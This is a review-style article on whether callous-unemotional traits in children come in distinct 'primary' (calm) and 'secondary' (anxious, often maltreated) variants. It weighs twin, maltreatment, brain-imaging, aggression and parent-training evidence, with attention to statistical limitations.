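### Could measurement error produce the same result?

The nonshared part includes measurement error, so it will seem to rise with anxiety if CU traits are harder to measure in anxious children. This is a concern in the British sample because its CU scale had only seven items and an internal consistency (how well the items agree with one another) of 0.56. Researchers usually want at least 0.70.

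Skewed scores can also create a false effect. Pelt, Schwabe and Bartels (2023), in *Bias in Gene-by-Environment Interaction Effects with Sum Scores*, explain how this happens with happiness questionnaires, where most people score near the top. Two very happy twins may not be equally happy, but the scale can't capture the difference, so they look more alike than they are.

With CU traits, the crowding would be at the bottom of the scale. If one twin is kind and the other exceptionally kind, both score 0 on a questionnaire about cruelty. Twins with higher scores have room to differ. If anxious children tend to have higher CU scores, nonshared influence will therefore seem to rise with anxiety even if it doesn't.

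This could explain part of the American result, because anxious American children tended to score slightly higher for CU traits. It explains the British result poorly, because anxious British children scored no higher than calm ones, yet the rise in nonshared influence was at least as steep.

Mothers may simply judge anxious children less accurately, and this is harder to rule out. A mother may not be able to tell whether a withdrawn child doesn't care or is too frightened to show that they do, and she may decide differently for each twin. When Tomlinson and colleagues repeated the American analysis with aggressive and disruptive behaviour in place of CU traits, nonshared influence did not rise with anxiety. So mothers don't seem to rate anxious children erratically in general, but this is only weak evidence about CU traits, because a tantrum is much easier to observe than a lack of remorse.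 Better tests would use ratings from teachers as well as parents, or analyse the questionnaire items separately, which Pelt and colleagues recommend as a way to correct for skew.

### Where abuse would appear in a twin study

A violent home can have *nonshared* environmental effects even when both twins live in it, because "shared" and "nonshared" describe whether an influence makes twins more alike or different. If a father beats both twins and both become callous, his violence counts as shared environment. It counts as nonshared if he singles out one twin, or if he beats both and only one becomes callous for reasons that aren't genetic.

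Parents treat twins differently from each other. Dahoun and colleagues combined 21 twin studies of childhood victimisation. For maltreatment, they attributed 37 percent of the differences between children to genes, 25 percent to the shared environment and 38 percent to the nonshared environment. The estimates depend a good deal on who reports the victimisation. For victimisation of all kinds, including bullying, the shared environment accounted for 10 percent of the differences when people described their own childhoods and 51 percent when parents, teachers or classmates did.

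Most twin studies of CU traits find little or no effect of shared environment, although *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* is an exception. If a quarter of the variation in maltreatment is shared between twins, this counts against the acquired route, but only weakly, because maltreatment is modestly correlated with CU traits. *Association between childhood maltreatment and callous-unemotional traits in youth* (Todorov, Devine and De Brito, 2023) combined 29 studies of 9,894 young people and found a correlation of 0.19, or 0.23 after correcting for imprecise measurement.

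Squaring 0.23 gives 0.05, so maltreatment could account for about 5 percent of the differences in CU traits even if the whole correlation were causal. A quarter of that is roughly 1 percent, which would be very hard to detect in a twin study. Maltreatment would also contribute only about 2 percentage points to the nonshared environment's share, which was 34 percent in one sample and 49 percent in the other. Most nonshared influence on CU traits in the general population must therefore come from something else, such as friends, illness, chance or error, so its size tells us little about the effect of abuse. Maltreatment could still matter much more among highly anxious children, but Tomlinson's data can't be used to test this because neither sample had a measure of trauma.

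Genes and environment can also interact, which makes twin studies' estimates of their separate contributions misleading. According to *Environment-by-PGS Interaction in the Classical Twin Design*, twin studies count an interaction between genes and the shared environment as genetic, and an interaction between genes and the nonshared environment as nonshared environment. Kimonis's theory that harsh parenting makes emotionally sensitive children callous describes such an interaction. If she is right and both twins have the same harsh mother, a twin study would attribute their callousness to genes, even though neither child would have become callous with a gentler mother. High heritability in the anxious group would therefore not refute her theory.

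### Did the anxious group suffer more maltreatment?

Todorov and colleagues planned to use their meta-analysis of 29 studies to test whether maltreatment is more strongly linked to the secondary variant than to the primary one. They could not, because most of the studies had used maltreatment to define the secondary group.

This badly distorts the results. In an invented example, a clinic sees 100 callous teenagers, 60 calm and 40 anxious, and half of each group suffered abuse.

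| How the researchers sort them | Abused in the "primary" group | Abused in the "secondary" group |
|---|---|---|
| By anxiety | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| By abuse | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| By both, dropping mixed cases | 0 of 30 | 20 of 20 |

Abuse is unrelated to anxiety in this clinic. But two of the three methods make abuse appear to explain the secondary variant completely, because they relabel or discard the 30 calm teenagers who were abused. Those 30 are the most important cases for the theory because they show that people who were abused can be callous and still be calm.

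As a substitute test, the meta-analysis compared samples with different average levels of anxiety and found that maltreatment and CU traits were more strongly linked in the more anxious samples. This fits the two-route theory, but only 11 studies had usable anxiety scores and the result was barely significant (p = 0.04). The test also compared samples rather than individual children. The link was stronger in samples from clinics and detention centres than in community samples, so something other than anxiety may explain the stronger link in the anxious samples.

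A newer and larger meta-analysis, *Child maltreatment increases the risk for callous-unemotional traits* (Zhong and Chan, 2025), adds to the doubt. It combined 37 studies of 26,010 people and found a similar overall correlation of 0.18, but the link was stronger in community samples (0.24) than in clinical ones (0.07), the opposite of the earlier result. Maltreatment was also linked much more closely to callousness (0.25) than to being unemotional (0.05). If abuse makes children callous by numbing their feelings, it should also be clearly linked to a lack of emotion. The weak link counts against the numbing theory but doesn't rule it out, because a child can be numb to sadness and still have obvious outbursts of anger.

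In the analysis by Todorov and colleagues, physical abuse, emotional abuse and both kinds of neglect correlated similarly with CU traits (0.17 to 0.23). Sexual abuse had no significant correlation. Maltreatment correlates about as strongly with depression and anxiety disorders, so it seems to raise the risk of many problems rather than callousness in particular.

Todorov and colleagues (2024) avoided the circularity by sorting young people on CU traits and anxiety alone. They used the FemNAT-CD sample of 885 young people with conduct disorder or similar behaviour problems and 946 without psychiatric disorders. Latent profile analysis divided those with behaviour problems into a primary group, a secondary group and two less callous groups. Some participants also described their childhoods in a questionnaire that scores each type of maltreatment from 5 to 25.

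| | Primary (62) | Secondary (42) | Anxious, less callous (65) | Calm, less callous (137) | No disorder (362) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse | 6.6 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Emotional abuse | 8.8 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Physical neglect | 7.6 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Emotional neglect | 11.9 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 8.0 |

Young people with either variant reported clearly more abuse and neglect than those without disorders. The two variants did not differ significantly from each other or from the less callous young people with behaviour problems. In this study, maltreatment was associated with behaviour problems in general and had no specific association with callousness.

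But these figures come from only 104 of the 297 callous participants, so the study could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation. The difference in physical abuse was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study this size would fail to detect a true difference like that at least three times in four. The primary and secondary groups may therefore differ somewhat.

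Anxious participants scored higher for emotional abuse than calm ones, by 0.8 points among the callous and 2.2 points among the less callous. So there is no sign here that anxious callous young people suffered more emotional abuse than we would expect from their anxiety alone.

*Victimization History and Posttraumatic Stress* (Tatar, Cauffman and colleagues, 2012) compared calm and anxious psychopathic youths among 355 incarcerated young people. The anxious ones reported more traumatic experiences and more past symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but not more of the dissociation that Porter's theory predicts. The groups were defined by anxiety, not trauma, so the difference in trauma is not circular. This result differs from the FemNAT-CD result but may not contradict it, because the study covered a broader range of events than maltreatment at home and young offenders are more likely to have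 lived through extreme violence. However, both studies relied on memory, and anxious people may recall or report frightening events more readily.

### Harsh parents and difficult children

Even a strong link between maltreatment and callousness would not show that maltreatment causes callousness, since a callous child can provoke harsh parenting. According to *Annual Research Review*, a meta-analysis of twin and adoption studies attributed more than 40 percent of the variation in harsh parenting to the *children's* genes. Callous parents may also treat their children harshly and pass on the genes for callousness.

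Adoption studies remove one of these explanations, because adoptive parents don't share genes with the child. The Early Growth and Development Study follows more than 500 American children who joined their adoptive families within days of birth, on average. Between the ages of about two and four and a half, harsh parenting predicted later callous behaviour, and callous behaviour predicted later harsh parenting. So the influence seems to run both ways, even when parent and child are not genetically related.

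The same project gives the best evidence that good parenting can offset inherited risk. Children whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous at 27 months, but only if their adoptive parents gave them little praise and encouragement. With warmer parents, the inherited risk made much less difference.

Genes can't explain differences between identical twins, so researchers can also compare pairs in which the parents treat one twin more harshly than the other. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* reports on 109 identical pairs, mostly teenagers from poor neighbourhoods in Michigan. The twin who got harsher treatment tended to be more callous. The link was clearest when the same person reported both the parenting and the callousness, which makes it less convincing, since a mother who is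 angry with one twin may describe that twin as callous. But the twin whom the mother said she treated more harshly also tended to be more callous according to the father, which is harder to dismiss. The twins' own reports of harshness did not predict either parent's view of their callousness.

A difference between identical twins doesn't show whether the harsh parenting or the callousness came first. One twin might have become colder for some other reason and then provoked the parents. The paper also describes an earlier study that followed twins over time and found that, at age seven, the twin who got more negative discipline was more callous. But the difference in discipline did not predict callousness at twelve once the researchers took earlier callousness into account. Harshness may matter mainly in early childhood, or much of the link at seven may have come from the children's effect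 on their parents.

Later experiences could matter. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues followed 8,958 British twin pairs from age seven to sixteen in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (2020). Genes accounted for 77 percent of the differences in how callous the children were at seven, but only 44 percent of the differences in how their callousness changed afterwards.

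These results show that parenting can affect callousness, but none of them separate calm children from anxious ones, so they don't show that it does so mainly in the secondary variant. The studies that do separate them give little support to that idea. When Humayun and colleagues looked back at how parents had disciplined the twins at age four, they found that the calm callous twins had received harsher discipline than average, while the anxious callous twins had received about the average amount. By seven, both groups were receiving similarly harsh discipline. The difference between the callous groups was not significant at either age, and the measure covered smacking and shouting, not serious abuse. But the theory predicts that the anxious group would have received harsher discipline early on, and there was no sign of that.

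FemNAT-CD found similar results in older children. Parents of children with either variant supervised them poorly, disciplined them inconsistently and hit them more often than parents of young people without disorders. The calm callous group's parents were also less involved than those of either less callous group with behaviour problems. This fits Karpman's later suggestion that neglect or rejection could also contribute to the primary form.

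Some studies do find a difference. Todorov and colleagues cite research on girls in which the secondary group had experienced more negative parenting. Their meta-analysis also describes a 2017 study by Meehan and colleagues in which the anxious callous group had faced more early family adversity and more mental illness in their mothers, but no more harsh parenting. The acquired route predicts this kind of difference. But a mother with an anxiety disorder can pass on genes for anxiety as well as make home life harder, so the finding also fits children who inherited their callousness and their anxiety separately.

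## Do the two variants respond differently to other people's distress?

As the two-route theory predicts, calm callous people tend to react less than anxious callous people to signs that someone is frightened or upset. This difference is some of the best evidence that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, but it is modest and most of the samples are small. Researchers also disagree about whether a history of maltreatment changes the reaction.

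The theory predicts that people with the primary variant react weakly to other people's distress. Some of its supporters expect people with the secondary variant to react normally or unusually strongly, while others expect their reaction to begin and then shut down.

The continuum view also allows for some difference between the variants, because anxious people may be more alert to anything unpleasant. But it predicts that anxiety has the same effect in people who are not callous.

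### Attention to pictures of distress

*Primary and secondary variants of juvenile psychopathy differ in emotional processing* (Kimonis, Frick and colleagues, 2012) reports on 373 boys aged 14 to 17 in a secure facility in Southern California. On a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, 165 scored above a threshold roughly equivalent to 30 on the youth version of the PCL-R. A cluster analysis of psychopathic traits and anxiety divided these boys into 122 primary and 43 secondary cases, and the two groups were about equally callous.

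The boys did a *dot-probe task*, which measures where a person's attention goes in the first moments after a picture appears. Each trial had four steps:

1. A cross appeared in the middle of the screen for half a second.
2. Two pictures appeared for a quarter of a second, one above the other. One might show a crying child and the other a fork.
3. The pictures vanished, and an asterisk appeared where one of them had been.
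4. The boy pressed a key to show whether the asterisk was at the top or the bottom.

A boy whose attention has shifted to the picture of the crying child should respond faster when the asterisk appears in the same place. His score is his response time after two neutral pictures minus his response time when the asterisk replaces a distressing one. If those times are 430 and 415 milliseconds, he scores 15.

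The secondary boys scored higher than the primary boys did, but not for pleasant pictures, such as puppies, so they were not just more attentive to all emotional pictures.

The paper reports a gap of 0.71 standard deviations, which is probably too high. The figure matches the result of a shortcut formula (twice the *t* statistic of 2.34, divided by the square root of its 43 degrees of freedom) that assumes two groups of equal size. The primary group was nearly three times as large as the secondary group, and the paper's other statistics imply a gap closer to 0.5.

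Neither group differed significantly from the less psychopathic boys in the facility, who scored in between. The primary boys may have had a deficit, the secondary boys may have been unusually attentive, or both. The study had no comparison group of boys who had never offended, which would have helped distinguish these possibilities. The result is only limited evidence against Larsen's view that psychopathic people have no reliable emotional deficit, because the primary boys did not do clearly worse than the less psychopathic boys.

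The result is more of a problem for the continuum view. Across the whole sample, anxiety scores did not correlate with attention to distress, so anxiety alone does not seem to explain why the secondary boys were more attentive. Anxiety may have mattered only among the psychopathic boys, but the published comparisons do not test this directly.

### Brain responses to frightened faces

Most imaging studies of callousness focus on the amygdala, a brain structure that helps people respond to threats, learn from punishment and react to other people's fear.

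Sethi, McCrory and colleagues (2018) report the closest match to the theory's prediction in *Primary and Secondary Variants of Psychopathy in a Volunteer Sample*. They used quartiles of psychopathic traits and anxiety to select 50 people with the primary variant, 100 with the secondary variant and 82 for comparison from 1,444 volunteers. The psychopathy measure covered only interpersonal and affective traits, so a long criminal record could not put anyone in a psychopathic group. The participants looked at emotional faces while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains.

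Fearful faces produced less activity in the amygdala and insula of the primary group than in the comparison group. The insula is involved in sensing one's own bodily state and in sharing other people's pain. The secondary group showed no deficit in either region, and low statistical power is not a good explanation because this group was twice the size of the primary group.

In the secondary group, fearful faces still produced less activity than usual in several other areas, including part of the superior temporal sulcus, which helps people interpret faces and movements. Both psychopathic groups also responded weakly in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in emotion and its control. The two variants may therefore share one abnormality and differ in others, which neither a simple two-route theory nor a simple continuum would predict.

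These participants were volunteers, and scoring in the top quarter of volunteers for callousness is very different from scoring 30 on the PCL-R. The method also excluded people with middling scores, which makes differences easier to find but leaves it largely unclear at what score they begin.

Meffert, Thornton and colleagues (2018), in *Moderation of prior exposure to trauma on the inverse relationship*, looked at trauma instead of anxiety. They scanned 72 young people with varying levels of disruptive behaviour and trauma as they judged whether faces were male or female. The faces ranged from neutral to an exaggerated 150 percent of a normal fearful expression, so the researchers could measure how steeply the amygdala's response rose as the fear intensified.

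Among young people with little trauma, those with a weaker amygdala response were more callous, but among those with a lot of trauma, those with a stronger response were more callous. If this is right, averaging all callous young people together would hide two opposite patterns.

In the same project, 66 of the participants said how much various social goals would matter to them if someone provoked them. The amygdala response was linked to their answers through CU traits, and this link also depended on trauma. So the difference may extend to what young people want in a conflict.

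Meffert and colleagues called their study exploratory, and it was small. If half of the 72 participants had high trauma, each group would have only 36 people, and chance alone could plausibly produce correlations as large as 0.33 in either direction.

*Independent Impacts of Maltreatment and Amygdala Volume on Worsening Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Venticinque, Marsh and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat the result in a sample about twice as large. The participants were 161 children and adolescents from around Seattle, 54 percent of whom had a history of maltreatment. The more callous participants had weaker responses to fearful faces in the right amygdala, as many earlier studies would suggest. But this relationship did not depend on maltreatment, and neither did the relationship between callousness and the left amygdala's response.

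This makes the reversal that Meffert and colleagues found less likely to be real, although the second study was only an approximate replication. It compared fearful faces with scrambled ones and did not vary the intensity of the fear. It also used a makeshift measure of callousness, built from general behaviour questionnaires. That measure included cruelty and lack of guilt, but also poor schoolwork and failure to finish things, which could reflect poor attention as easily as a lack of concern.

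Two other results from the Seattle study raise doubts about how much the amygdala's response can explain. The response was most strongly linked to callousness at the low end of the scale, and it differed less between moderately and very callous participants. An amygdala scan may therefore be a poor way to tell highly callous people apart, which a test for the two variants would have to do. The strength of the amygdala's response also did not predict who became more callous over the next 18 months. Maltreatment and a smaller amygdala both did, but amygdala size did not account for the effect of maltreatment.

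### Recognising what someone feels

A child who cannot tell that another child is frightened has little reason to feel sorry for them. Mark Dadds, Eva Kimonis and colleagues studied this possibility in *Are impairments in emotion recognition a core feature of callous–unemotional traits?* (2018), with an interest in whether callous children with a lot of adversity or anxiety differ from other callous children. In her later review, Kimonis cites the study to support the view that the secondary variant lacks the problems with fear and distress typical of the primary variant.

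Results in adults are less clear. Kimonis and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Bagley, Abramowitz and Kosson in which men listened to sentences and identified the speaker's emotion. When the sentences were in a foreign language and the men could judge only by tone of voice, the primary psychopaths made more mistakes than non-psychopathic men, while the secondary psychopaths did not differ reliably from either group. When the speaker used a flat voice and the men had to rely on the meaning of the words, both psychopathic groups did worse than the non-psychopathic men.

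So the secondary variant may have difficulty with some emotional information too. Working out an emotion from the meaning of a sentence takes more deliberate thought than hearing it in someone's voice, which could be why both groups struggled with it.

*Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear* found that offenders with more callous traits were worse at recognising fear but no worse at recognising other emotions. Accuracy was unrelated to any of the anxiety measures, so the study gives no sign that anxiety protects people from this difficulty. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because anxiety could still make a difference among the most callous offenders without affecting the others.

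The theory is about how people react to others' distress, so imaging and bodily measures also test it more directly than emotion-recognition tasks do.

### Startle, heart activity and reported feelings

People blink when they hear a sudden loud noise, and they usually blink harder if they are looking at something threatening. Kimonis, Fanti and colleagues (2016) reported in *Affective startle potentiation differentiates primary and secondary variants of juvenile psychopathy* that threatening pictures increased this startle reflex more than usual in incarcerated boys with the secondary variant, and less than usual in those with the primary variant.

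Other research on fear is mostly consistent with this. Gao and Raine cite a review of 17 studies that concluded that fear is weaker in primary psychopathy and more intact in secondary psychopathy. *Variants of Callous–Unemotional Traits in Middle Childhood* describes a study in which anxious callous children startled more and had more bodily arousal than calm callous children in response to violent, fearful and angry material.

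These experiments mostly measure how people react to a threat to themselves, not to another person's suffering. The evidence about fear also has exceptions. In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016) scanned primary psychopaths, secondary psychopaths and controls while they learned that a signal predicted something unpleasant. They found that the psychopaths' amygdalas were more active. A weak response to frightened faces therefore does not mean that the amygdala is underactive in every situation.

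The 2025 Portuguese survey of fears did not compare the two variants, but it found that people high only on the callous and manipulative traits were generally no less fearful than people low on both sets of traits. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the groups did not differ significantly in their fear of watching a fight, seeing one person bully another or being around sick people, which were among the items closest to other people's suffering.

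*Variants of Callous–Unemotional Traits in Middle Childhood* comes closer to testing reactions to distress. Children aged 8 to 10 from Brooklyn watched two sad and two happy clips, each two minutes long, from the family film *Homeward Bound*. They had to imagine what the main characters were feeling. During one clip of each kind they showed that emotion on their faces, and during the other they kept their faces still.

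The researchers grouped the children by CU traits and anxiety, and included anxious children who were not callous. They measured *respiratory sinus arrhythmia*, the amount by which the heartbeat speeds up and slows down with breathing. This measure reflects activity in the branch of the nervous system that calms the body. After each clip, the children rated how they felt, with lower numbers for worse feelings.

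| | Calm, not callous | Anxious, not callous | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart measure: sad clip, showing emotion | 109 | 122 | 104 | 146 |
| Heart measure: sad clip, face still | 109 | 127 | 109 | 145 |
| Heart measure: happy clip, showing emotion | 110 | 127 | 111 | 144 |
| Heart measure: happy clip, face still | 113 | 123 | 114 | 146 |
| Feeling: sad clip, showing emotion | 2.15 | 2.10 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
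| Feeling: sad clip, face still | 2.25 | 2.16 | 2.64 | 1.98 |

The children with the secondary variant had the highest heart measure throughout. Across the four clips combined, it was reliably higher than in both the primary group and the calm children who were not callous, but the differences within single clips were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The paper interprets the high figures as a sign of poor emotional regulation. This is possible, but the difference was nearly as large during the happy clips as during the sad ones, so the secondary group seems to have had a higher level in general rather than a particular reaction to the characters' distress. High activity in the calming branch also usually goes with a calmer body, which makes it an odd sign of a strong reaction. A second heart measure, which reflects the branch that prepares the body for action, showed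 no difference between the groups.

The children's own ratings are easier to interpret. The primary group reported feeling less bad than the secondary group during the sad clip in which the children kept their faces still, but the groups did not differ during the other sad clip. This is only weak evidence that children with the primary variant feel less sadness.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they sorted people differently. Sethi's team and the two studies of incarcerated boys divided callous people by anxiety, and all three found differences in the predicted direction. Meffert's and Venticinque's teams used trauma or maltreatment, and their results conflicted. Sorting by maltreatment groups children differently than sorting by anxiety does, so it could miss a real difference between the variants or find one unrelated to anxiety.

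But the definitions cannot explain why the two studies of maltreatment disagree. Chance is a plausible explanation, since the reversal appeared in the smaller sample. The different tasks are another, since one measured the amygdala's total response to a frightened face and the other measured how much that response increases as the fear becomes more intense.

The variants differ most clearly in quick, largely automatic reactions, such as where attention goes within a quarter of a second or how hard a person blinks. These differences shrink or disappear in tasks that allow more time for thought, such as working out an emotion from the meaning of a sentence. If this pattern is real, the variants differ mainly in the first moments of a reaction.

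One study with a large sample could settle much of this if it measured anxiety and maltreatment separately, showed everyone the same faces and included anxious people who are not callous. None of these imaging studies did all three.

### Absent and suppressed reactions

A person with an *absent* reaction feels nothing when they see someone crying. A person with a *suppressed* reaction begins to feel something and then shuts it down, perhaps out of habit and without noticing. Both might say the crying did not affect them, and both might walk away.

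The difference matters because Kerig's theory of numbing depends on suppression. Questionnaires and emotion-naming tests cannot detect suppression because they record only the end result. Ordinary brain scans measure changes in blood flow over several seconds, so a response that starts strongly but quickly fades might look like a weak one.

Pictures shown too briefly for people to become aware of them are more useful, because people cannot deliberately suppress a reaction to a face they do not know they have seen. Viding, Sebastian and colleagues (2012) showed children fearful faces in this way in *Amygdala Response to Preattentive Masked Fear in Children With Conduct Problems*. Venticinque and colleagues cite the result as evidence that callous children's amygdalas respond weakly.

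Viding's paper also describes an experiment in which a flashing pattern temporarily kept faces out of children's awareness. In the more callous children, fearful faces took longer than neutral ones to reach awareness. Other imaging of young people with behaviour problems and psychopathic traits found weak amygdala responses to fear without any extra activity in the frontal regions that control attention. Together, these results suggest that many callous children have a weak initial reaction to other people's fear.

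These results do not show which variant those children had, because the researchers did not sort them by anxiety. A long-practised habit of numbing might also work automatically, before the child is aware of seeing a face. To rule that out, researchers would have to follow children from before the maltreatment began.

The startle reflex is too quick to control on purpose, and researchers have compared it in the two variants. It was weak in the primary boys and strong in the secondary ones, at least for threats. The dot-probe result also fits this pattern, but distressing pictures still slowed the primary boys down. A boy with no reaction to a crying child should score about zero. The average score in the facility was −19, and the primary boys' average was lower than the less psychopathic boys' average of −18.

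Taken literally, this means that they turned their attention away from distress, which would itself be a reaction. Alternatively, pictures of distress may be more complicated than pictures of forks and slow everyone down a little. Researchers could test which explanation is right by comparing these trials with ones in which the asterisk appears on the opposite side from the distressing picture. A boy who turns away from distress should respond faster in those trials, while a boy who is only slowed by a complicated picture should be equally slow in both.

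Suppression should be easiest to see when researchers measure feelings and bodily reactions together. In the film experiment, the secondary children reported feeling as bad during the sad clips as the other children did, so they showed no sign of numbness. But they were 8-to-10-year-olds without psychiatric diagnoses, and Kerig's theory is mainly about teenagers with severe trauma. The same paper describes a study of 418 adolescents in treatment, in which the secondary group suppressed their feelings more. However, the researchers had used emotional regulation to form the groups, so the difference partly reflects how they defined them.

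So far, the secondary variant seems to involve a strong reaction to distress more than a suppressed one. That reaction may be alarm, which could explain why people react strongly without caring. Kimonis and colleagues cite evidence that physically abused children pay too much attention to angry faces and have trouble looking away, probably because anger at home has meant danger. The researchers suggest that highly reactive children are so overwhelmed in upsetting situations that they miss the cues from which other children learn guilt and empathy. Maltreated children are also less likely than others to comfort an upset classmate, and more likely to withdraw or attack.

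This makes a strong amygdala response ambiguous. Venticinque and colleagues treat a strong response to another person's fear as a sign of empathy, since it tends to go with helping people in real life. Trauma researchers usually treat the same response as alertness to threat. A frightened face can mean that the person needs help or that something dangerous is nearby, and the scan looks much the same either way. To tell sympathy from alarm, researchers would need to give people a chance to help or to escape, and record their choice along with the brain's response.

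## Do the two variants behave and respond to treatment differently?

Anxious callous people often have more problems, including violence and distress, than calm people who are equally callous. Whether they respond differently to treatment is much less clear. In the most direct comparison so far, young children with either variant became less callous at about the same rate, whereas Karpman would have expected a difference.

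### Planned and reactive aggression

Psychologists distinguish *proactive* aggression, which is planned and has a goal, from *reactive* aggression, which is an angry, poorly controlled response to provocation. A boy who waits until a classmate is alone to take his phone by force is being proactive, while a boy who punches a classmate over an insult is being reactive. According to *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates*, earlier research linked proactive aggression to callousness and low anxiety, and reactive aggression to impulsiveness and high anxiety. One might therefore expect mostly planned aggression from the primary variant and mostly angry outbursts from the secondary variant.

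Angry outbursts seem to be common in the secondary variant. Kimonis reports that, among antisocial people, those with the secondary variant have the highest rates of reactive violence and of rule-breaking in institutions. But planned aggression isn't unique to the primary variant. In a 2021 comparison of 167 at-risk teenagers, the secondary group reported more planned and reactive aggression than the primary group. Nobody had yet identified these teenagers as antisocial, so the result doesn't depend on who gets caught. But the researchers used trauma as well as anxiety to tell the groups apart, and most of the secondary group had documented histories of maltreatment, so the extra aggression may have more to do with maltreatment than with anxiety.

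The gap also varies a lot between samples. Among 1,170 teenage boys in the American justice system, the two variants were about equally aggressive. Among 45 children aged three to seven at a Sydney clinic, Fleming and colleagues found that parents rated the anxious callous children 1.12 standard deviations more aggressive than the calm callous ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in callousness. The same parents supplied the anxiety ratings that defined the groups, so some may have rated everything as worse because they were exhausted.

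These results complicate the idea of two routes to one outcome. The groups match on callousness because researchers select them for it, but the secondary group often behaves worse. Its members don't necessarily care less about other people. A teenager who mistakes a glance for a threat may attack out of fear, and such an attack is poor evidence of how much he cares. The two-route theory can still fit these results if the shared outcome is only indifference to others, not behavior in general.

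### Self-harm, drug use and later life

Callousness and impulsiveness seem to have opposite relationships with self-harm, at least in girls. *Suicidality and Personality Pathology in Adolescence* reports that, among 184 young people, impulsive psychopathic traits were associated with suicide attempts and self-injury, even after adjusting for depression (an odds ratio of 4.08, where 1 means no relationship). CU traits had no clear relationship with suicide attempts in boys, but girls with more of these traits were less likely to have attempted suicide (an odds ratio of 0.24). This figure combines calm and anxious callous girls. If the calm girls account for most of the apparent protection, the anxious ones may have little or none, which would fit the higher number of suicide attempts among women prisoners with the secondary variant.

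Among the 1,170 boys in the justice system, the two variants used alcohol and marijuana at similar rates over four years. This does not fit well with Kimonis's description of greater substance use problems in the secondary variant. Poor impulse control helped to explain drinking particularly among the secondary boys, so the two groups may have drunk similar amounts for different reasons.

The longest follow-up began with 754 American seventh-graders, some from high-risk backgrounds. Goulter, Craig and McMahon (2021), in *Primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits in adolescence*, compared the variants at age 25. The secondary group had committed more violent offences than the primary group and had more emotional and behavioural problems, more sexual partners and more risky sex. They also scored lower for happiness and wellbeing than both the primary group and people who had been low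 in callousness and anxiety.

The researchers identified the variants about 12 years earlier, so these adult problems cannot have influenced the grouping. The violence is better evidence for a distinct variant than the unhappiness, because anxious people are often unhappy whether or not they are callous.

Psychopathic traits are fairly stable over shorter periods. *Stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in at-risk adolescents* reports on 162 teenagers in residential care who answered the same questionnaire twice, about 11 months apart. Around 70 percent showed no reliable change, 15 percent improved and 15 percent got worse. Being male, having high psychopathic traits at the start, and having fewer emotional problems such as anxiety predicted higher CU traits at the second assessment. This hints that callousness persists less in anxious teenagers, but the study did not compare the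 two variants.

### A therapy adapted for callous children

Children with high CU traits tend to do worse in treatment than other children with behaviour problems. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* cites a review in which 18 of 20 studies supported this. Many of these children improve, but their behaviour is worse than that of the other children before treatment and often remains worse afterwards.

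One common treatment is Parent-Child Interaction Therapy (PCIT), in which a therapist coaches parents while they interact with their child. Parents first practise warm, attentive play. They then learn to give praise for good behaviour, withhold attention from tantrums, and use calm, predictable time-outs. Georgette Fleming and Eva Kimonis adapted it for callous children in three ways:

1. Therapists coach parents more explicitly in warmth and emotional responsiveness.
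2. Children earn tokens for good behaviour as well as getting time-outs for bad behaviour, because a child who is not afraid of punishment may still work for a reward.
3. A new third phase trains emotional skills. Children learn to spot sadness and fear in photographs, then practise in role plays and finally in real exchanges with their parents.

Each phase has seven one-hour sessions. Families who finished all 21 took about 36 weeks on average.

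*Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2022) compared the adapted therapy with standard parent–child interaction therapy (PCIT) in a randomised trial with 43 families. In the three months after treatment, improvements in behaviour faded in the standard group compared with the adapted group, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The adaptation therefore seems to help callous children keep their gains, but the trial was small.

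All three changes target problems associated with the primary variant: cold parenting, fearlessness and insensitivity to distress. The third could even be a bad idea for children with the secondary variant, who may already be too sensitive to distress. To compare the variants, Fleming and colleagues (2023) combined 22 children from the adapted arm of the trial with 23 from an earlier pilot study. They classed the 17 children with clinically high anxiety as secondary and the other 28 as primary. Following Karpman and Porter, they predicted that the secondary group would do better.

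| Parents' ratings | During treatment | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| CU traits | both groups improved at a similar rate | no significant difference |
| Affective empathy | no significant improvement in either group | no significant difference |
| Aggression | secondary group improved faster | both groups kept their gains |
| Frequency of bad behaviour, and defiance | secondary group improved faster | primary group kept its gains, secondary group lost some |
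| Anxiety and other emotional problems | secondary group improved faster | both groups kept their gains |

Callousness fell by about 0.14 points a week on the 72-point inventory, or roughly 5 points (about half a standard deviation) over a typical course of treatment. Many children still had high scores afterwards. Three months later, among children who had finished treatment, 58 percent of those with the primary variant and 36 percent of those with the secondary variant were below the clinical cut-off for CU traits. These percentages work out to 11 of 19 children and 4 of 11, which is too few to show a real difference.

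The theory predicts that relieving secondary children's anxiety should make them less callous. The secondary group's emotional problems improved faster than the primary group's, but their callousness did not, which does not fit that prediction well. Concern for others may take longer than three months to recover. Many of these children may also have been anxious for reasons unrelated to trauma, which the researchers did not measure.

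CU traits improved while affective empathy did not, which is also odd because lack of empathy is part of the definition of CU traits. Critics think the empathy questionnaire mostly measures how easily a child catches other people's bad moods, so it may have missed an improvement in empathy. Alternatively, the children may have learned to behave more considerately without feeling more empathy.

### Did the anxious children relapse?

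The study's most quoted result is that the secondary children improved faster but lost some of their gains. The faster improvement could be partly *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. Parents often seek help when a child's behaviour is unusually bad, so it may improve somewhat even without therapy. The secondary children started with much worse behaviour, so regression could have improved their scores more. The study had no untreated comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from the therapy.

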